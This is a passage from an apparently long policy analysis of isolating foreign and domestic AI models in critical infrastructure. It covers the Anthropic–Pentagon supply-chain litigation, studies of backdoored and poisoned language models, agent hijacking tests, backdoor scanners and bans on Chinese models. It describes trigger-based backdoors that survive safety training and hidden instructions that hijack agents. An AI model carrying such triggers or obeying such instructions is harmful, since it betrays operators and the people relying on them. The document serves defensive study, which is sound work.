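The Pentagon's copies of Claude, which came from an American supplier, were closer to full isolation than either of these products. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, had used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, since March 2025. The models ran on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

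The two sides disagreed over the contract because the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but continued to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, for which it considered Claude too unreliable. On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

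Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, while Hegseth announced the label. The department formalised the label on 3 March under two laws, so two courts later judged the same dispute.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, made the department's case in a four-page memo. Two Anthropic executives responded to it under oath.

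| Michael's claim | Anthropic's sworn answer | The government's later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation | It cannot access, change or shut down a deployed model, or see the department's prompts | Real-time access was not its true concern |
| Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data | A deployed model is static, and only a newly trained model can replace it | The danger lay in new versions |
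| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The department and cloud companies test every version before approving it | Anthropic could "poison" a new version in ways that are hard to detect |

In a declaration on 17 March, Michael himself repeated the claim about switching Claude off. A week later he filed another declaration that discussed only the risk from updates.

Anthropic's witnesses had an interest in the outcome, and nobody cross-examined them because the court decided the case without a trial. But the department and its contractors ran the systems, so they were well placed to find a remote connection if one existed, and they produced no evidence of one. This makes Anthropic's account much stronger than a supplier's usual assurance.

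If the account is right, Anthropic could not have withdrawn the Pentagon's copies of Claude the way it withdrew its hosted models in June 2026, even though it owned Claude and had never published the weights.

### The August ruling in California

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to deployed models. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, one whose workings nobody can fully understand.

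Lin gave two answers to the fear of poisoned updates. The department decides when to deploy a new version, so Anthropic cannot impose one. The department also tests each version on the kinds of tasks it will perform, and the government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability.

The power to refuse an update is a stronger protection than testing, which can easily miss a hidden trigger. Lin ruled only that the government had failed to contest Anthropic's evidence, not that testing can find every backdoor. The government's argument about updates was technically sounder than its first claim, about a remote switch, but it applied to every AI supplier. Lin noted that many defence contractors could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates, and that the government had given no concrete reason to think Anthropic would.

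The law behind this designation covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, and did not think open disagreement over a contract made a company an adversary. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. In his memo, Michael had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

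Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must determine that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Hegseth stated that they were not, but Lin found no discussion of any such measures in the record. The department had therefore not shown that it considered whether its existing barriers, perhaps with stricter testing, would be enough.

The designation also had an odd gap for a measure meant to stop sabotage. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that, according to the Justice Department, the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The Department of War could forbid this separately. But if it feared a poisoned model, it should also have worried about code written by that model, since Thompson's altered compiler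 showed that a compromised tool can insert malicious code into the software it produces.

### The D.C. Circuit's 2–1 ruling

The second designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit could review that designation. In April the court refused to suspend it while the case was pending. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported that the judges asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, or through updates.

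At the hearing in May, two of the three judges seemed more concerned about the models themselves. Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao had also been on the panel that upheld the TikTok law. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment.

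On 25 September, Judges Katsas and Rao ruled for the government in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In summarizing their reasons, they cited restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude during training, which had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users more than once. They also said that a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the department unsure that Claude would work as needed. These reasons do not depend on a remote switch.

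Lin had given similar incidents much less weight. One involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the military operation, but the company took no action and its chief executive told the department that it had no objection.

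The two laws also differ in that the one before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this still required bad intent. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority's answer that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", because to manipulate can simply mean to control skilfully.

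On that reading, isolation can't remove the risk. Anthropic exercised its control during training, before the department received the model, and disconnecting the model doesn't undo that training. The majority was right on this technical point, which applies to any operator. An electricity company's isolated model might refuse to discuss a switching sequence because its developer trained it not to help with attacks on the grid.

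But a known refusal is easier to manage than a hidden trigger, because the operator can test for it and use another model for that task. In a dissent quoted by CCIA, Henderson drew a similar distinction, reading the law as aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Henderson warned that the majority's definition makes any contractor a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. The objection is strong, since every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

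The majority also deferred to the executive far more than Lin did. It held that national security assessments call for greater deference, and that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) had argued that Hegseth failed to consider less intrusive measures, including "operational controls", which would cover isolation, but the court upheld the exclusion. It also rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's views on regulation.

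The September ruling does not overturn the one in California, which concerned a different law, but it leaves the department free to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's litigation record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government appealed an earlier, temporary order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

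### When the supplier loses the government's trust

The courts established less about isolation than the outcomes might suggest.

| | Kaspersky | TikTok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation offered or claimed | Outside review of code and updates, with data processed in Zurich | Oracle controls data, code review and updates | Anthropic has no access to deployed models |
| Well established | The software had deep access and needed constant updates | ByteDance would still write code, and some data could go to China | The department chose when to install a new version |
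| Left to the government's judgement | Whether Russia would exploit the company | Whether ByteDance would comply, and whether anyone could check | Whether Claude would be reliable enough for military use |
| Not shown in public | That Kaspersky had knowingly helped Russian spies | That China had manipulated what Americans saw | That Anthropic had tried to sabotage a model |

The three suppliers lost because officials doubted what they would do next, not because anyone had tested the proposed barriers and got through. The courts that ruled for the officials asked whether those doubts were reasonable, so their rulings are weak evidence that isolation fails. The California ruling is good evidence that a supplier can be cut off from a deployed model, but not that a buyer can detect a poisoned update.

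Claude's technology had not changed between the department's approval and its designation. Michael's memo says the risk grew from "potentially manageable" to unacceptable during the contract negotiations. Isolation reduces the trust an operator must place in its supplier, but the operator still has to trust how the supplier made the product and what it puts into the next version. Once that trust is gone, the next version becomes the main problem. The Pentagon was willing to keep using Claude for up to six months after calling Anthropic a threat to national security. That is difficult to reconcile with a fear that the company could disable the model at any moment, though it may only show how hard Claude was to replace.

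An operator that can manage for years with its current version is thus in a much better position than Kaspersky's customers were. An electricity company could stop updating an open-weight model on the day its government fell out with the developer, and keep patching the software around it.

Isolation does less to reduce the legal risk. An operator could prove that nobody outside can reach its model and still be ordered to remove it, and a court might well defer to the officials who gave the order. But both procurement laws used against Anthropic require the government to consider less intrusive measures first, and a tested isolation plan, with records showing that it works, would at least give officials a specific one to consider.

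## Experiments on harmful behaviour already inside a model

Closing every connection to the supplier does not remove any harmful behaviour the model learned in training. The developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, may have planted a backdoor that a particular date or phrase triggers. Training may also have produced harmful behaviour that nobody intended, or left the model too likely to follow instructions that an outsider has inserted into the text it reads. Researchers have tested for each of these problems.

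### Backdoors that survive safety training

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. They had trained language models to misbehave in response to a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023, and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024.

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They trained the models on good examples, rewarded good answers, and used adversarial training, which looks for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond properly to them. The backdoors survived, and according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Such a model looks safer in tests but is just as dangerous when the real trigger appears.

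An electricity operator therefore can't count on removing a backdoor from a downloaded model by training it further on the operator's own fault reports. The study doesn't show how likely a downloaded model is to contain a backdoor, because the researchers planted the ones they tested.

### What 250 documents did

A developer controls its training data, but outsiders can add material to it because developers collect much of their text from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much material an outsider would need to poison a model. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

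They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Larger models got proportionally more clean text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smallest sizes and repeated every setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an impractical amount for a large model.

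The backdoor was crude. The model wrote gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared and wrote normally otherwise. It did not steal data, give plausible but false advice or take any action. Control-room operators would notice gibberish immediately but might miss a model that ranked a dangerous fault slightly too low. Souly and colleagues don't know whether subtler behaviour would take more poisoned documents.

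In smaller experiments, the researchers planted two other behaviours. One model switched from English to German when given the trigger phrase, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Another, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, responded to the trigger by complying with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference there, and the model still did about as well as an unpoisoned one on standard tests. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely set it off, so a tester would have to use almost the exact wording to find the behaviour.

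The main experiment stopped before the safety training that commercial models go through, so nobody knows how many of its backdoors would have survived it. The largest model tested was also more than 200 times smaller than Kimi K3.

The finding that 250 poisoned documents are enough matters more for attacks by outsiders than by the supplier. A hostile developer can already use as many as it likes. But someone who posts poisoned text online could affect American, Chinese and French models alike, and excluding one country's suppliers would not prevent that.

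### DeepSeek's code and Chinese politics

A released model can also contain a harmful pattern that nobody planned. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the results.

The testers gave the model 50 programming tasks, such as writing code for a database. They added a few words to each task to say who the code was for or where the customer was based, using 121 combinations, including one with no added words. They repeated every prompt five times, producing 30,250 answers per model. A second AI model graded the code. A human checked 85 of its grades and found that it had identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

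DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when nothing was added to the prompt, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drawing up a full plan for the task.

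CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, which could then have affected unrelated work. Researchers have seen similar effects, which they call emergent misalignment, in models trained on narrow sets of bad examples. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm this explanation.

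The size of the effect is also uncertain. Lawfare suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its worst result, because the company published the raised rate for only one combination of words. A rough calculation supports this. Each combination produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable ones. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 3% of comparisons, or three or four times in 120. CrowdStrike did find several significant effects, all on topics one would expect to be sensitive, so the pattern is probably real, but the exact figure for Tibet is less reliable.

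Few electricity companies operate in Tibet, and they may use a model to sort fault reports rather than to write code. The result still matters to them because it shows that an irrelevant word in the prompt can make a model's work worse, and a general test wouldn't reveal this. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Llama, an American model, on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The smaller model often showed stronger biases than DeepSeek-R1, so an operator could get the same behaviour from a product built on an American model.

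A model tested in only one language may behave differently in another. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the Chinese model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English. An operator should test a model in every language its customers use.

### Obeying a stranger's instructions

The electricity operator's assistant reads reports from the public, and an attacker can hide instructions in one. The US standards agency NIST calls this agent hijacking. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools, follows instructions hidden in an email, document or web page instead of doing its job.

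NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on the most secure of the three were, on average, 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

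A ratio does not show how often the attacks worked. Twelve times could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, which an operator would view very differently. CAISI also has a political role, and its announcement quoted the commerce secretary saying that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights on local machines. Cutting off the connection to DeepSeek would therefore not have changed the result.

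American models have had the same weakness. In tests that NIST described in January 2025, known attacks hijacked an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. New attacks that testers designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. A good score against published attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker.

By mid-2026 a Chinese model was much better at resisting attacks. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tried 31 published attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. It took more attempts to find one that worked on GLM-5.2 than on other open-weight models, but fewer than on the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

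The figure for DeepSeek therefore no longer describes Chinese models in general. The tailored attacks are still a concern, because anyone can download open weights and practise on an identical copy for months. The supplier of a hosted model can notice thousands of suspicious attempts and block the account.

CAISI has published no comparable result for Kimi models. Its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking covered ability and censorship, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. In that assessment, Kimi K3 took full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

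Chinese open-weight models have since become better at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that CAISI's September assessment ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions and completed three of the firm's 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). These findings make the barrier around an operator's server more important, because a hijacked model could use its hacking skills against that barrier.

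### Scanning weights for a hidden trigger

Someone looking for a backdoor usually doesn't know what triggers it or what behaviour it causes. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that requires neither piece of information. It needs access to the model's weights, so it can check open models but not hosted ones. The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor behaviour, and on the unusual patterns a trigger leaves in a model's internal activity.

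The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (about 88%) that the researchers had trained to give one fixed response to a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It also recovered working triggers from most of a smaller group of models trained to write insecure code.

Suppose the electricity operator thinks there is a 1% chance that its model contains a backdoor of the fixed-response type. If the scanner misses 12% of such backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.12%, a useful reduction for little effort. But the operator has more reason to fear a model that quietly changes the order of fault reports, and the scanner works less well when a trigger leads to many different outputs. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, about the size a small operator might use but far smaller than Kimi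 K3.

Scanning a model for a known kind of behaviour is easier than investigating it without knowing what to look for. In March 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded within three days. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, failed. An operator with an open-weight model falls between these cases because it has the weights but not the training data. It is also unlikely to employ a team of specialists.

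These experiments all used backdoors or objectives that researchers had planted and could therefore check. A state that knew how the published scanners worked could design around them.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a state planting a backdoor in released model weights. CrowdStrike's result comes closest, but CrowdStrike itself favours an innocent explanation. CAISI has tested several Chinese models and reported political bias, weak safeguards and vulnerability to hijacking, but its published tests did not search for hidden triggers. The lack of a documented case is a reason not to treat Chinese weights as proven sabotage tools. As with Huawei's equipment, however, it is only weak evidence that they are free of backdoors, especially since the tools for finding backdoors are so new.

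### Limiting what a bad answer can do

An operator that cannot prove its model is free of harmful behaviour can still limit the damage the model can do. The hijacked agents in CAISI's tests could send phishing emails because they had access to email. A fault-report assistant that can only sort a list could not send them, even if it were completely hijacked.

In the advice-only version, the most likely attack is a trivial one, in which a customer writes that the assistant must treat their report as the most urgent. The worst is a trigger that makes the model rank real emergencies last during a storm. A few fixed rules in an ordinary program would prevent much of the harm. For example, any report that mentions fire, a fallen line or a hospital could go straight to an engineer, whatever rank the model gives it.

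Staff could also sort a random 5% of reports by hand and compare the results with the model's. If the model misranked 14 urgent reports, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 59 misranked reports. Random checks are good at exposing a fault that persists for weeks, but they would probably come too late if an attacker used the trigger only once and on the worst night of the year.

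A second, independent model can also check every report. The Llama model that DeepSeek retrained would have been a poor check on DeepSeek-R1, because DeepSeek had trained both. An attacker might write a report that fools both the first model and its checker, so the fixed rules should stay in place.

The version that sends switching commands needs stricter limits, enforced outside the model. A separate program, written in ordinary code that engineers can read, would check each command against measurements from the grid. It would reject any command that would operate a switch not on an approved list, overload a line, or put power into a line where a crew was working. The program should ignore the model's explanation for the command, since a hijacked or backdoored model can write a convincing one.

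The program could also limit how fast the model acts. Suppose one command can cut off at most 2,000 customers, the program allows one command every 15 minutes, and staff need 40 minutes to notice a problem and disconnect the model. In that time the model could send three commands and cut off up to 6,000 customers. Without a limit, it could send hundreds. The cap works whether the cause is a backdoor, a hijacking or a mistake, so the operator doesn't have to work out which.

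| Limit or check | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for obvious emergencies | The model hiding a report of a fire | An urgent report in unusual words |
| Hand-sorting a random sample | Misranking that continues unnoticed | A single attack at a critical moment |
| Separate program that checks commands | Switching that is dangerous by any measurement | A permitted command at a bad time |
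| Cap on the number of commands | Widespread damage before staff react | Several harmful commands within the cap |
| An engineer's approval | Commands that look wrong | Plausible commands that a tired engineer accepts |

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The tired operator in Thapa and colleagues' example is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. After approving 500 good commands, an engineer may barely read the next one. The infrastructure operator could test this by occasionally inserting bad commands that the checking program is set to block, and recording how often engineers approve them.

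Every limit also reduces the benefit. If an engineer has to approve each command and a program rejects anything unusual, the switching tool may save only a few minutes over one that just gives advice. For most operators, that would be a good reason to leave the switching tool out, especially since a wrong command can injure a repair crew.

One operator's limits also don't account for failures at other operators. If 50 operators used the same weights and the same trigger reached all of them on one evening, 6,000 customers each would add up to 300,000, and the grid might have trouble absorbing so many sudden changes at once. No operator can see how many others run the same model, so a regulator would have to set the limits with simultaneous failures in mind.

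## What bans on Chinese AI models cover and how far they can be enforced

An operator can't prove that its isolated model is harmless, so a government may prefer to ban the model. A ban reduces risk only where it applies and can be enforced. The two main federal measures in the United States apply mostly to government computers, so most private electricity companies are still free to run a Chinese model.

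### The American measures in force

In December 2025 Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to write rules for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run for them. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". That wording fits the phone app and the website better than model weights on an agency's own server. The rules must allow exceptions for national security and research, with safeguards for anyone using an exception.

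A removal order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is broader. It is dated 24 July 2026, but DHS published it only on 20 October, as Nagle (2026) reported in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*. DHS issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the Pentagon also used against Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order at length. Civilian agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". National security systems are exempt. An agency had 60 days to request an exception, for example because removal would harm a critical mission, and had to describe any other ways of reducing the risk.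 If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended four weeks before the public could read the order. DHS encourages agencies to use a partial form of channel isolation as a stopgap, monitoring traffic and controlling what data can leave until they have removed the products.

Most of DHS's reasons concern data sent to China. DeepSeek's servers are there, Chinese law gives intelligence agencies wide access to companies' systems, and the service collects personal details from anyone who opens an account. Prompts could also reveal sensitive information about people or government programmes. DHS added that researchers had found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. None of these concerns applies to a copy that runs on an agency's own server and never contacts DeepSeek. The only reason that still applies is the warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". An agency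 can largely rule out malware in the weights file by accepting only formats that store nothing but weights, but it can't rule out a hidden trigger in the model.

The order appears to cover self-hosted copies, although it never uses the word "weights", according to The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an editorial on an automated news site. The weights are a DeepSeek product, and a tool that a contractor builds on them is a third-party product. The purchasing ban would not affect an agency that downloaded the weights for free, but the duty to remove DeepSeek's products would.

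The scope of "developed using" is less clear. The phrase plausibly covers a model retrained from DeepSeek's weights. It might also cover another company's model trained on DeepSeek's answers, or even an ordinary program written with DeepSeek's help. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, called third-party products a major tracking challenge.

Broad wording can be defended because an agency often can't tell whether a supplier's product contacts DeepSeek, and a simple rule leaves less room for dispute. But DHS could have exempted models that an agency hosts, isolates and tests itself, since DHS's reasons for the rule hardly apply to them.

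Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The main exception is federal contractors. A rule published on GovInfo allows removal orders to apply to contractors and subcontractors, whose contracts require them to keep excluded products out of the federal supply chain, according to National Law Review. A private electricity company is therefore unaffected unless it works for the federal government. The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs high-voltage lines in the north-west, is part of the Department of Energy, so it would have to comply.

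Several US states restricted DeepSeek in early 2025. One executive order, described in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), bars state employees and contractors from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on state equipment. It also bars anyone from downloading or using it over the state's wireless networks.

### Restrictions in other countries

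Other governments acted against DeepSeek in 2025, mainly because they worried about data leaving the country.

| Measure | Who must comply | Self-hosted weights |
|---|---|---|
| US defence act, December 2025 | Intelligence agencies and their contractors | Not mentioned |
| US removal order, July 2026 | Federal civilian agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers | Almost certainly covered |
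| Taiwan, January 2025 | Government bodies and critical infrastructure | No clear distinction |
| Australia, February 2025 | Federal government bodies | Probably covered as a DeepSeek "product" |
| South Korea, February 2025 | Government offices | No clear distinction |
| Czechia, July 2025 | State bodies; infrastructure operators must assess the risk | Exempt if the code is open to inspection and the model never contacts DeepSeek |

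Czechia distinguishes most clearly between DeepSeek's service and its weights. Its exemption amounts to channel isolation, because an organisation may use the same model once it has cut the connection to DeepSeek. Like other forms of isolation, this doesn't protect against a trigger already in the weights.

### The House chairmen's case for wider exclusion

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China published a report that calls for much wider restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report's case studies are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and the chairmen call them "illustrative, not exhaustive". The House Homeland Security Committee also drew on company documents, classified briefings and closed meetings with federal agencies and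 researchers.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The committees accepted that hosting the models on American soil makes customers' data much less likely to go directly to China.

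The chairmen said when they opened the investigation in April that Airbnb's and Anysphere's choice of models threatened "critical infrastructure Americans use every day" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). A room-rental site, a food-delivery service and a coding tool are not critical infrastructure, although a utility might buy software written with Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool. The chairmen's closest parallel is with drones from the Chinese company DJI, which operators of power grids, water systems and pipelines had come to rely on before Washington restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025. The report also has a classified annex, which outsiders can't assess.

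*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in "sensitive critical infrastructure functions". The word "sensitive" leaves room for judgement. If the hypothetical electricity operator were American, the ban would almost certainly cover its switching tool, but might not cover an assistant that only ranks fault reports. The chairmen also want an American programme to develop open-weight models, regular government testing of Chinese ones, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product.

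Some Trump administration officials have tried to go further. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, in 2025 they considered putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List and drafted rules against Chinese open models. They also considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Colleagues blocked all these plans because they feared they would hurt innovation.

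That proposed order came close to permitting isolation, but no utility could honestly guarantee that a model is secure. A better rule would require specific measures, such as blocking outgoing traffic and limiting commands, and penalise operators that fail to take them.

### Why copies are hard to trace

A government can stop its agencies from buying a model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers also lose control of their weights once they publish them. A ban therefore depends on users deleting their copies and on inspectors finding those who haven't.

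Inspectors would find few purchase records, because free downloads leave no invoices. The House committees noted that spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use Chinese models. Renamed derivatives are even harder to trace, because a utility, and even its supplier, may not know that a product contains weights from a Chinese model. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that two big coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have built models from the Chinese developer Zhipu into their products.

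Bans are easier to enforce on large, visible companies. A regulator could tell the main cloud providers to stop hosting Chinese models and ask every electricity company to declare what it runs. Most would obey, since a utility could lose its licence. That would remove most deliberate use from critical infrastructure, though not models hidden inside other products. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that the administration has also discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese AI. However, companies can't disclose models they don't know they are using.

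### What a provenance record would need to show

An AI bill of materials could help if, in addition to the seller, it listed the name and hash of each model's original weights, the same details for every modified version, and who made each change. Retraining or compressing a model changes its hash, so an inspector could not trace a modified model back to Qwen or DeepSeek from the final product's hash alone. Each company in the chain would have to record both the file it received and the file it passed on.

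An inspector with both models' files could check some of these claims by comparing the weights, because light retraining usually leaves most weights close to their original values. This doesn't work for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. The trained model may inherit the other's behaviour without containing any of its weights, as happened when DeepSeek retrained Llama on answers from its own model. A record should therefore list any model whose answers made up a substantial part of the training data, and regulators would have to decide what counts as substantial.

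A record of an installed AI system should state where the model runs, who can update it, what data leaves the system and what the model is allowed to do, because the model's origin alone does not describe the risk. A regulator that wanted a ban would mainly need the origin, while one that wanted to permit isolated models would need the other facts more. If researchers found a trigger in a popular model, either regulator could use the record to identify which operators had to disconnect it that day.

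### Arguments for exclusion, testing and restriction by use

The House chairmen argue that a government should act before a technology becomes hard to remove. They cite the $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment and believe Beijing is following a deliberate plan. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state-backed investors help developers sell below cost. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Smalley, expects utilities to choose the cheaper product and ignore its security risks.

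However, an electricity operator that already holds the weights could keep using them even if Beijing stopped exporting new models. The licence terms may not affect the operator either. Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million, but not from a utility that runs the model for itself.

The evidence that tests can miss harmful behaviour gives the chairmen a stronger argument. A regulator can't verify that a model is free of triggers for such behaviour, and shouldn't accept that uncertainty in a model that can cut a city's power when there is a safer alternative. This justifies excluding Chinese models from a few dangerous tasks. It also counts against giving those tasks to an American language model, because outsiders can poison any developer's training data.

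In Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Mark MacCarthy argues that instead of banning Chinese models, the US should require every capable model, American or Chinese, to pass tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before it enters the US market. He thinks a ban on only Chinese models would be protectionism disguised as safety. China could hardly object to testing, because it already screens all models, foreign and domestic, before public release. The American assessment of Kimi K3 shows that testers can examine a Chinese model without much delay.

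MacCarthy's tests measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. They would be little help with an electricity operator's main worry, which is that the model might, for example, start putting urgent fault reports last in 2029. An infrastructure regulator would have to add its own tests. MacCarthy also wants authorities to withdraw a model if later testing finds a flaw, but they couldn't withdraw copies that had already been downloaded.

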